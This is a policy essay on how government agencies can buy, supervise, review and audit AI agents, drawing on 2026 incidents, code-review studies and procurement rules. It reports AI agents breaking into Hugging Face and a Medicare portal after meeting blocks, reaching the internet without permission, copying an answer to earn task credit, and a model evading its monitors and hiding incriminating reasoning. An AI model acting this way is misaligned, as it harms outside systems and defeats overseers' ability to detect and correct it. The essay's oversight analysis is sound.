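Central buying may do more, because a few experts can then serve many agencies, including small ones that could hardly do all the testing and contracting themselves. In July 2025 OMB told agencies to consolidate purchases through GSA, and the next month GSA announced government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GSA also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can use several companies' models. It tested these models for reliability before awarding multiyear contracts, and chose to pay by use because it did not expect most employees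 to use them much.

The drawback of buying centrally is that the terms may not fit a particular job. FEMA's order for disaster planning went through a GSA arrangement, and FEMA could not require testing under that order. GSA's experts can find out which model is most reliable on general questions, but to learn whether it reads a veteran's medical file correctly, they would need help from someone at Veterans Affairs who can read such files.

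## Supervising an AI agent compared with supervising a contractor

An official supervising an AI agent has the same five tasks as one supervising a caterer: specifying the work, watching it, recognising faults, getting them corrected, and accepting or rejecting the result. An agent is much easier to watch than a caterer because software can record everything it does. But its work is no easier to specify, and recognising its faults still takes someone who knows the work. An agency can also run thousands of copies of one agent, so the amount of work to check may grow much faster than the number of people able to check it.

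### Specifying the work

Open-ended work is hard to specify, whether a contractor or an AI agent does it. A statement of work for a dining hall can set the number of meals and the standard of hygiene, but nobody can list everything a good caterer does. An agency that wants an AI agent to draft decisions on benefits claims has the same problem. It might require 95 percent of the drafts to be correct, but the mistakes in the other 5 percent could be misspelt names or refusals to pay people who are entitled to money. The agency needs someone who knows benefits claims to say which mistakes the specification should rule out.

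When a specification has gaps, a contractor's employees fill many of them with common sense, or they ask. An agent may do something nobody thought to forbid. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking up public spending on medicine in Australia ran into blocks on government websites and broke into one of them. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that it "didn't accept no for an answer". A human researcher would probably have written to the department or reported that the figures were unavailable. A specification for an agent should therefore say what it must do when it cannot finish the task, which few people would think to put in a researcher's contract.

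The buyer can also limit what an agent can do. A contractor's employee who has no authority to spend government money may still order something and leave officials to argue about the bill. An agent with no access to the payment system normally can't pay anyone. But limits on access may not prevent every problem. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software, gave a hypothetical example at a conference in November, MeriTalk reported. An AI system with permission to read maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans could combine them into an assessment of which units are likely to have readiness problems. The Army would have protected each source properly but not decided who may see the assessment.

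A commander cannot give a caterer new duties, but anyone with an account can usually give an AI agent a new task without a contract amendment. An agent that the agency tested on benefits claims may therefore be drafting pension appeals within hours, before anyone has checked whether it drafts them well.

The buyer's main advantage is that it can test agents beforehand. The agency can give three competing agents the same 500 old claims and repeat the test after every update, whereas an Army unit can't ask three caterers to run the same dining hall for the same month. However, the quality of the test depends on the claims used in it.

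### Watching the work

No COR can watch a dining hall around the clock, but software can record every search an agent makes, every document it opens and every draft it writes. The record lasts, so on Friday an official can open Tuesday's log and see that the agent never searched the earnings database.

The vendor often runs the software, so the contract must give the agency access to the logs for long enough to be useful, in a form its staff can read. Some of the people who read them will also need security clearances. Edwards reported that the Pentagon plans to extend GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, where presumably fewer people will have permission to look at what the agents do.

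Somebody must also read the logs, and an agency can easily make this an extra duty, as the Army did with the COR's job. A benefits officer who has her own claims to decide will tend to put off reading a log that nobody has asked her about. Diners may complain about a contractor's dirty kitchen, but a claimant whom an agent wrongly refuses may not complain, because he may assume that the refusal was correct.

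### Two break-ins in the summer of 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents give some idea of how long harmful actions can go unnoticed, even by the company that built the agents. Neither victim was supervising an agent it had bought. OpenAI was testing the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and they broke into the systems of two outside organisations. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The other was Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare; an agent entered its statistics portal.

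The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. These dates are in Australian time, and some accounts date the break-in to 18 June.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
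|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents' part | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of the break-in | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the Australian government |

OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents as the intruders at Hugging Face, and by then Hugging Face had made the attack public. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its part when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

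Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs. Around the end of May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not have to stop. OpenAI has since conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Its staff had the information but did not recognise what it meant or did not get it to someone who would act on it. Some CORs in Afghanistan had failed in much the same way.

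The Medicare break-in went unnoticed for longer. OpenAI found it nearly eight weeks later, when it reviewed billions of test and training runs, and then took another four weeks to tell the government. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI emailed a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where Services Australia's security staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Albanese criticised the company's delay, but also wanted the investigation to find out why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

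The logs were useful because people could review them later, whereas no inspector could go back and check two months of dinners already served. But the logs helped only once somebody searched them for this kind of behaviour.

A government buyer would have one advantage that Services Australia lacked, a contract that could require the vendor to report such an event within a day or two. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that the decision to notify was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, and the government now plans to make reporting compulsory. Faster notice seems possible. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its tests in real time. He said this had allowed it to report another intrusion to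 the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

OpenAI had built the agents, kept the records and employed people who study how such systems misbehave. Few agencies have all three advantages, so in this respect the buyer would be in a worse position than OpenAI.

### Recognising a fault

A careless cook usually shows it in other ways, such as a dirty apron, but an AI agent's wrong decision may be as neatly written as a right one. The agent's log makes some faults easy to find, such as a search it never ran. But if the agent read the right document and misunderstood it, the reviewer has to understand the document to notice the mistake.

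Reviewing agents' work takes time as well as knowledge, and the time can be estimated separately. Suppose an agency runs 200 agents that each do 40 tasks a day, and reviewers check 5 percent of those 8,000 tasks. At six minutes each, the 400 checks take 40 hours a day, so the agency needs five full-time reviewers.

Suppose also that one task in 1,000 is faulty, so that eight faults occur each day. Let *q* be the share of tasks that reviewers check and *r* the probability that they recognise a fault when they see one. They catch any particular fault with probability *qr*, and their chance of catching at least one of the eight is

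1 − (1 − *qr*)⁸.

If the reviewers check 5 percent of tasks and always recognise a fault, this comes to about 34 percent. If they recognise a fault half the time, it falls to about 18 percent.

| Share of tasks checked | Full-time reviewers | Chance of catching at least one fault a day if reviewers always recognise one | The same chance if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5 | 34 percent | 18 percent |
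| 10 percent | 10 | 57 percent | 34 percent |
| 20 percent | 20 | 83 percent | 57 percent |

All the inputs are invented. The calculation assumes that reviewers pick tasks at random, that faults are unrelated, that six minutes is enough to review each task, and that reviewers stay equally alert throughout the day.

On these assumptions, five reviewers who recognise every fault find as many as ten who recognise half. An agency's supervision can fall short either because its reviewers have too few hours or because they know too little.

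Even the expert team catches, on average, only two of the 40 faults in a five-day week. A sample this small can be used to estimate how often the agents go wrong, but it leaves most of the faults in place. The estimate will also be too low if the reviewers lack the knowledge to recognise faults, and the less they know, the lower it will be. Reviewers who recognise half of the faults in their sample will report one fault in 2,000 tasks when the true rate is one in 1,000.

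Reviewers would find it hard to stay alert, because each would read 80 files a day and come across a real fault about once in 12 or 13 working days. Reviewers also flag good work by mistake. If they did so 1 percent of the time, together they would raise four false alarms a day, or ten for every real fault in their sample.

An agency might reasonably decide to accept the faults. If its clerks used to get one claim in 100 wrong, they would have made 80 mistakes in the same 8,000 claims instead of eight. But the agency can make this comparison only if someone competent has measured both error rates.

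### When every copy makes the same mistake

The least realistic assumption is that the faults are unrelated. Two cooks in two dining halls usually make different mistakes, but 200 copies of one agent are likely to make the same mistake. If an update causes all the agents to misread a form that appears in one claim in 100, they will get 80 claims a day wrong. Reviewers who know the form and check 5 percent of claims have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one of these errors on the first day, and one may be enough to lead them to the rest. But if the reviewers can't read the form correctly either, they could miss every error even if they checked all the claims.

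Repeated errors make expertise more valuable because a competent reviewer can find them more easily than scattered errors, and because they do more damage when no competent reviewer is checking the work.

How reviewers choose their sample also matters more. Suppose the eight daily faults all came from a single agent with the wrong settings. A random sample of 400 tasks would have a 34 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the reviewers read all 400 tasks done by ten agents, their chance of picking the faulty agent would be 5 percent.

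Checking 5 percent of the 25,000 daily sessions that Williams reported for the Pentagon's agents, at six minutes each, would take about 16 full-time people, though many sessions probably take longer to check. The Pentagon could easily afford 16 people, but it would have much more trouble finding 16 who understand all the kinds of work that its more than 100,000 agents do.

### What happened to code review

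Software companies have already faced this problem. A programmer submits a change to a product as a "pull request", which a colleague traditionally reviews before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year.

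The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, and by then AI had written about 90 percent of the changes. The total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
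| Any review by a person | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| A review with a written comment by a person | 39 percent | 21 percent |
| An automated review by AI | 19 percent | 84 percent |

Allowing for the growth in volume, people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, so the reviewers had not become lazy. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and approved about twice as many as before without comment.

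It is less clear whether this did harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which may mean many of the old reviews were unnecessary. But He and colleagues point out that reversals are a crude measure, because they miss faults nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. They regard the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out a slower one.

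The study covers one company that was keen on AI and did not limit its developers' spending on it. The developers also chose when to start using it. The study's more cautious estimate is that AI increased each developer's output by a factor of about 1.5 and that other changes at the company account for the rest of the doubling. The review figures only describe what happened, and the company might have cut back on human review even without AI.

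*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and this share held steady after AI agents came into use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. Review rates were lowest for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their rate fell below 30 percent, but it had been only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such tools were common, so part of the difference probably reflects who these people are and how they work.

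Code should be one of the easier kinds of AI output to supervise, because reviewers write code themselves and can run the program to see whether it fails. A benefits agency would probably start with fewer qualified reviewers and no equivalent test. But the software company had set a target for output and none for review, whereas an agency could let the number of reviewers determine the number of agents. In the worked example, each reviewer supports 40 agents, so an agency with three reviewers would run 120. GAO asked the Pentagon for a similar standard on how many contracts one contracting officer's representative (COR) could handle, but did not get it.

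### Correcting the agent

A correction to an AI agent can reach every copy at once, whereas a caterer can retrain one cook who undercooks the chicken while another in the next dining hall keeps making the same mistake. Army recruiters have a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star, which uses a collection of approved guidance to answer questions such as which waiver an applicant needs, according to MeriTalk. It is simpler than an agent, but corrections work the same way. If one of its documents is out of date, every recruiter who asks about that subject may get the same wrong answer, and replacing the document should correct the answer for all of them.

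An agency can often correct an AI agent's documents and instructions itself. If the fault is in the underlying model, the agency normally depends on the vendor to fix it, and the contracting officer has to use the usual contract remedies. A caterer who loses money over a dirty kitchen knows how to fix the problem, but an AI vendor may not know why its model misreads a form, and fixing that error may cause another. The agency therefore has to test the agent again after every correction.

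It also has to deal with the work already done. An error that affects 80 claims a day and goes unnoticed for 20 working days affects 1,600 claims. The log should allow officials to find them all, which they could not do with 1,600 meals that a contractor had cooked badly. But deciding the claims again, at half an hour each, would take one person 20 weeks, and some claimants will have gone without money in the meantime.

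An official can switch off 200 agents far faster than she could dismiss a contractor, but the right to stop the work is of limited use if the agency has nobody else to do it. If a clerk can handle 40 claims a day, as each agent does, the agency would need 200 clerks to replace the agents, and by then it may not employ that many. A base with one caterer and no Army cooks is in the same position.

### Accepting the work

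An agency accepts an agent when it approves the software for use, and accepts the agent's work each time an official relies on it. The agency can test the software properly before approving it, though the result may not hold for the next version. When the work arrives, an official may do no more than click to accept it. At the software company, reviewers approved about half of the changes without comment. Some of them had no doubt read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but the record would look the same if they had not read it.

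Under performance-based contracts, officials judge only the result, which is riskier with an AI agent than with a contractor. Axios describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a program during training at OpenAI. It instead obtained the original, copied the answer and received credit for completing the task. Anyone who saw only the result would have judged the work excellent. A commander would object to a caterer who made good meals with food stolen from another base, and officials should likewise check how an agent reached its results, at least for a sample of tasks.

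Some faults are quick to find. In August 2025 Australian academics reportedly discovered that a report on welfare compliance cited works that did not exist and misstated a court judgment, according to the AI Incident Database. Deloitte, a consulting firm, had written the report for Australia's employment department for $439,000. It later acknowledged limited use of generative AI, issued a corrected version and refunded part of the fee. The department had bought a report from a contractor, not an AI agent, but in either case it would have needed to check the work on delivery. Looking up a reference takes a few minutes and no knowledge of AI, and apparently nobody at the department had done it.

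## What can stand in for in-house expertise

An agency that cannot hire enough experts may be able to borrow them from a government testing institute, an outside auditor or the company that sold the AI agent. It can also have a second AI system review the agent. These substitutes mostly supply knowledge about AI, which agencies struggle to hire for, and much less knowledge of the agency's own work, such as which benefits claims are valid.

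### Government testing institutes

A specialist who can test advanced AI models is expensive, and a small agency may need one only a few times a year. If a government employs such people in one institute, they can test each new model once and tell every agency what they learn. The Gansler Commission similarly proposed that the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) manage all contracts for deployed forces once they were signed.

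Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), created in 2023, gives an idea of what in-house expertise costs. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. Leading AI companies also let it test models before release, which an ordinary buyer could hardly arrange.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a much smaller body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which CAISI received $10 million, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11 million and describes a plan to raise it to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law,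 thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That would be slightly more than AISI's budget, which is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound.

More money for CAISI would not necessarily help agencies supervise what they buy. NIST lists faster innovation and American technological dominance as aims of the increase. Agencies also need to see CAISI's findings. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on advanced models (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). Secrecy can be justified, since a detailed account of how a model attacks networks might help an attacker. But if the reports are right, an agency would have to get the findings privately or do without them.

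A 2026 AISI finding supports pooling experts. In July, the institute warned that low-budget tests may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, because a model may achieve more with more computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes its warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An office that tries out an agent for an afternoon is unlikely to discover what it might do with more time and computing power.

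Much of AISI's other work concerns dangers to the public. In October it published a study of whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological research tools from limited information. In another study, it found that leaving dangerous material out of a biological model's training data made the model safer, but that further training by someone else might undo this. These are sensible subjects for a national institute, but they are of little use to an official who wants to know whether an agent can read a pension form.

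Test results also go out of date. When AISI published its first report on trends in AI, no model in its tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In October 2026 AISI published an inquiry into an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people will install. An agency relying on the earlier report would have had no warning of such behaviour.

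Even a current and thorough test of a model covers only part of what an office uses. An AI agent is a model plus the office's instructions, its documents and permission to use certain systems. Two offices can use the same model, one to draft letters and the other to stop payments. AISI might tell both that the model seldom tries to break into other computers, but it would not know that the second office had given its agent last year's pension rates.

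An institute also has too few staff to supervise the agents. If AISI lent its 100 technical staff to the Pentagon, each would have to watch more than 1,000 custom agents.

### Outside auditors

An auditor can get access that a customer can't, and can check whether a company does what it claims. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes such auditing as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their safeguards work. For an agency with no data scientist, a competent auditor's opinion should be more useful than the vendor's marketing material. The opinion's value depends partly on who pays the auditor and who may read the report.

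On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and work with an independent auditor or evaluator. A board committee of independent directors receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

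Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards. Each company presumably chooses and pays its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. A director who learns of a fault can order the staff to fix it, which may be the fastest way to protect every customer. But the accord does not give an agency that uses the product the right to be told about the fault.

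Illinois has gone further and passed a law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that requires large developers of advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The developer pays the auditor, but may not make the payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must have experience employing or hiring people who understand the safety of advanced models. These protections are useful, but a developer that dislikes one auditor's report can still hire a different firm the next year, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has some reason to be lenient.

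The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer has reason to fear leaks of its secrets, but an auditor who can't take proper notes may have trouble checking a complicated safety test afterwards.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. Two state offices also get the redacted version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. An agency elsewhere would therefore see only the public, redacted copy unless its contract gave it more.

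The Illinois audit is also limited to whether a developer has followed the law's rules on managing and disclosing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Most buyers want to know something else about their agents. A developer could pass every year while its agents refused valid benefits claims. The auditor's report would still help an agency worried about an agent escaping human control, but the agency would have to check the benefits claims itself.

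A yearly audit may come after the developer has replaced the model. The Gansler Commission had a similar objection to sending more auditors to Iraq, where they mostly examined records after the event. Outside evaluators who work inside the company could look at problems as they arise. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding such evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

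Embedded evaluators would resemble the DCMA staff who work in tank factories, except that DCMA's staff work for the buyer. Evaluators who depend on the company for their pay and access might hesitate to challenge it, and they can help an agency only if the company lets them tell customers what they find. A law or contract could settle both points before the evaluators start.

Congress is considering a draft bill that would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, DLA Piper reports. Developers would still hire the auditors, but an auditor might be more careful if it could lose its licence. The government would then need someone who knows enough to judge the auditors.

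### The seller's reports and records

The seller usually knows more about an AI agent than anyone else, and a contract can require the seller to share some of that knowledge. The General Services Administration (GSA) introduced a standard clause for this purpose on 19 October 2026. It applies to new GSA purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. Officials may add it to existing contracts.

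MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describe GSA's terms for AI contracts. Each term is useful only to an agency that has someone to act on it.

| What the agency gets | What it needs in order to use it |
|---|---|
| A summary of the steps the system records | Someone who knows which steps the work requires |
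| The right to run automated tests of the model | Realistic cases with known answers |
| Notice of material changes | Time and people to test the new version |
| Notice of security incidents within 72 hours, then daily updates | Someone who can decide quickly whether to keep using the system |
| The right to suspend use at any time | A person with the authority to do so, and another way to do the work |

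The notice of changes fills a gap in the White House budget office's rules, which only recommend that agencies ask for it. An official who tested an agent in March should now hear about a major update in April.

The clause on the summary of steps covers what the system records but does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. If the summary shows only that an agent searched the earnings database, a benefits officer may want to see the search itself, because a mistyped date of birth would return the wrong person's earnings or none. That detail may be in a fuller log, but Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that GSA left logs out of its definition of the model's data outputs. An agency that wants full logs for several years would be wise to ask for them in a separate term.

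If Services Australia had been a customer with a 72-hour notice term that covered the Medicare break-in, it would have heard within three days of OpenAI finding the break-in, not four weeks later. But the term would not have shortened the eight weeks before that, because the 72 hours start when the contractor discovers the incident. The Illinois law also has a 72-hour rule, but the developer reports to the state, and the Medicare break-in probably did too little harm to qualify.

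GSA's notice terms also don't cover most ordinary poor work. An agent that wrongly refuses 80 claims a day has not leaked or damaged any data, so the vendor might have nothing to report. The clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, but sets no maximum error rate. An office that needs 95 percent of claims decided correctly has to add that requirement to the contract.

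Vague terms can burden both sides. GSA's earlier drafts required models to follow "unbiased AI principles". In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'*, procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman said that cutting most of this language reflected how unworkable it was, technically and contractually. An official who could not tell whether a model had met the requirement would have struggled to enforce it.

The company that signs the contract may not control the model either. If a small firm builds a benefits agent on OpenAI's model, it may depend on OpenAI to learn about changes and security incidents, as Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out. The firm is still responsible to the government for its supplier. The deadline for notifying the agency may not start to run until the firm learns of a change or incident, so the firm needs a similar notice term in its own contract with OpenAI.

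Vendors also publish test results. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a test, prompted by the Hugging Face break-in, that measures how often a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48 percent of cases, compared with 0 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

This is encouraging, and OpenAI is well placed to design such a test, but it also has a product to sell. A buyer should at least ask how many times OpenAI ran the test. If it ran the test 100 times, for example, a model that fails 1 percent of the time would still have a better than one in three chance of showing no failures. The buyer should then ask whether its own tasks resemble those in the test. Someone with modest training could ask both questions, though judging the answer to the second takes knowledge of the office's work.

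### AI systems that review other AI systems

An AI reviewer can read every task, which human reviewers cannot do. In the earlier example, 200 agents complete 8,000 tasks a day, eight of them badly. Five people who together check 400 tasks a day at random will find about two of the week's 40 faults, even if they recognise every fault they see.

Now suppose an AI system reads all 8,000 tasks and flags 80 percent of the faulty ones and 4 percent of the good ones. It passes about 326 tasks a day to the human reviewers, including, on average, 6.4 of the eight faulty ones. The same five people now find about 32 faults a week instead of two, and have time to check another 74 tasks a day. These figures are invented to illustrate how an AI reviewer can be useful even if most of its alarms are false.

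The software company's experience is weak evidence that AI reviewers can stand in for human ones. Human review declined there without a rise in reversed changes, perhaps because the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or perhaps because there was little to catch.

In this example, the staff can learn what the AI reviewer misses only by using the 74 spare checks. If they use them on a random sample of the tasks it passed, they will find a missed fault about once in 65 working days, so measuring the reviewer's performance well would take years. It is faster to plant some old claims with known mistakes and see how many the reviewer flags, but someone who knows benefits claims has to choose them.

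The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent. If both use the same model, a form that confuses one may well confuse the other. Using another company's model should reduce this problem but probably not eliminate it, because companies train their models on much of the same material. Both systems also read the same file, so a false statement in a claimant's letter, or text written to manipulate an AI system, may mislead both.

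Suppose the agents misread a form in 80 claims a day and the AI reviewer passes every one. With 74 random checks a day, the staff would have a slightly better than even chance of seeing at least one of these claims on the first day, and about a 98 percent chance within a week. If they read only the flagged tasks, they would never see any of them. Even with random checks, the staff would have to know how to read the form to recognize the error.

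These calculations assume that the agent makes only honest mistakes. An AI reviewer may also have to detect misconduct. One way is to read the agent's chain of thought, the text that many models write while working through a problem. If an agent writes that it will copy the answer because the task is too hard, the reviewer can flag this before anyone relies on the result.

OpenAI uses automated monitoring whenever its outside customers have Astra use tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, describes this as an additional layer of protection that takes significant computing power. It also acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information.

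Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from such tests, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. The evidence shows that monitoring can fail, but gives little reason to think Astra commonly evades it in normal use.

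The decline makes other results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or the flagging may have missed more of its misbehaviour. OpenAI's other tests suggest that at least part of the improvement is real, but a buyer who saw only the number of flags could not know that.

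The problem may grow because OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers several times and so may do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

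An agency has little control over how companies design their models, but it can avoid relying on the chain of thought alone. It can check which records the agent opened, what it sent and whom it paid, and compare these actions with what the work required. Software that the agent cannot alter should record them. For a benefits claim, a simple program could check whether the agent searched the earnings database before refusing, without a second AI system, but a benefits officer would have to tell the programmer that the search matters.

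### What the buying office has to supply

Somebody in the buying office has to state what the office needs. An institute can measure how often a model makes mistakes, but it cannot know whether the office would rather pay ten people who are not entitled to money or refuse one who is. That choice affects what the contract should require, what the tests should include and what the AI reviewer should flag.

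The same person, or a colleague, has to judge the advice. An agent could get a good report from AISI, pass an audit, have the 97 percent accuracy its vendor claims and raise few alarms with an AI reviewer, yet still turn down most widows who had changed their names. Someone who had decided such claims before might notice that approvals for widows had fallen, and read 20 of their files. She should know when to call a data scientist, but would not need to know how to build a model.

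She also needs to be able to stop the work. GSA's clause gives the government the right to suspend a model at any time, but the agency has to decide which official may exercise that right. If she has to ask a distant contracting officer, she is in the position of a contracting officer's representative (COR) who could see the bad wiring but not order the repair. If her manager's reputation depends on how many people use the agent, she may struggle to get an answer. The agency could avoid some of these problems if, before deploying the agent, it gave her written authority to suspend it. It could also keep enough clerks to decide urgent claims while the agent is off.
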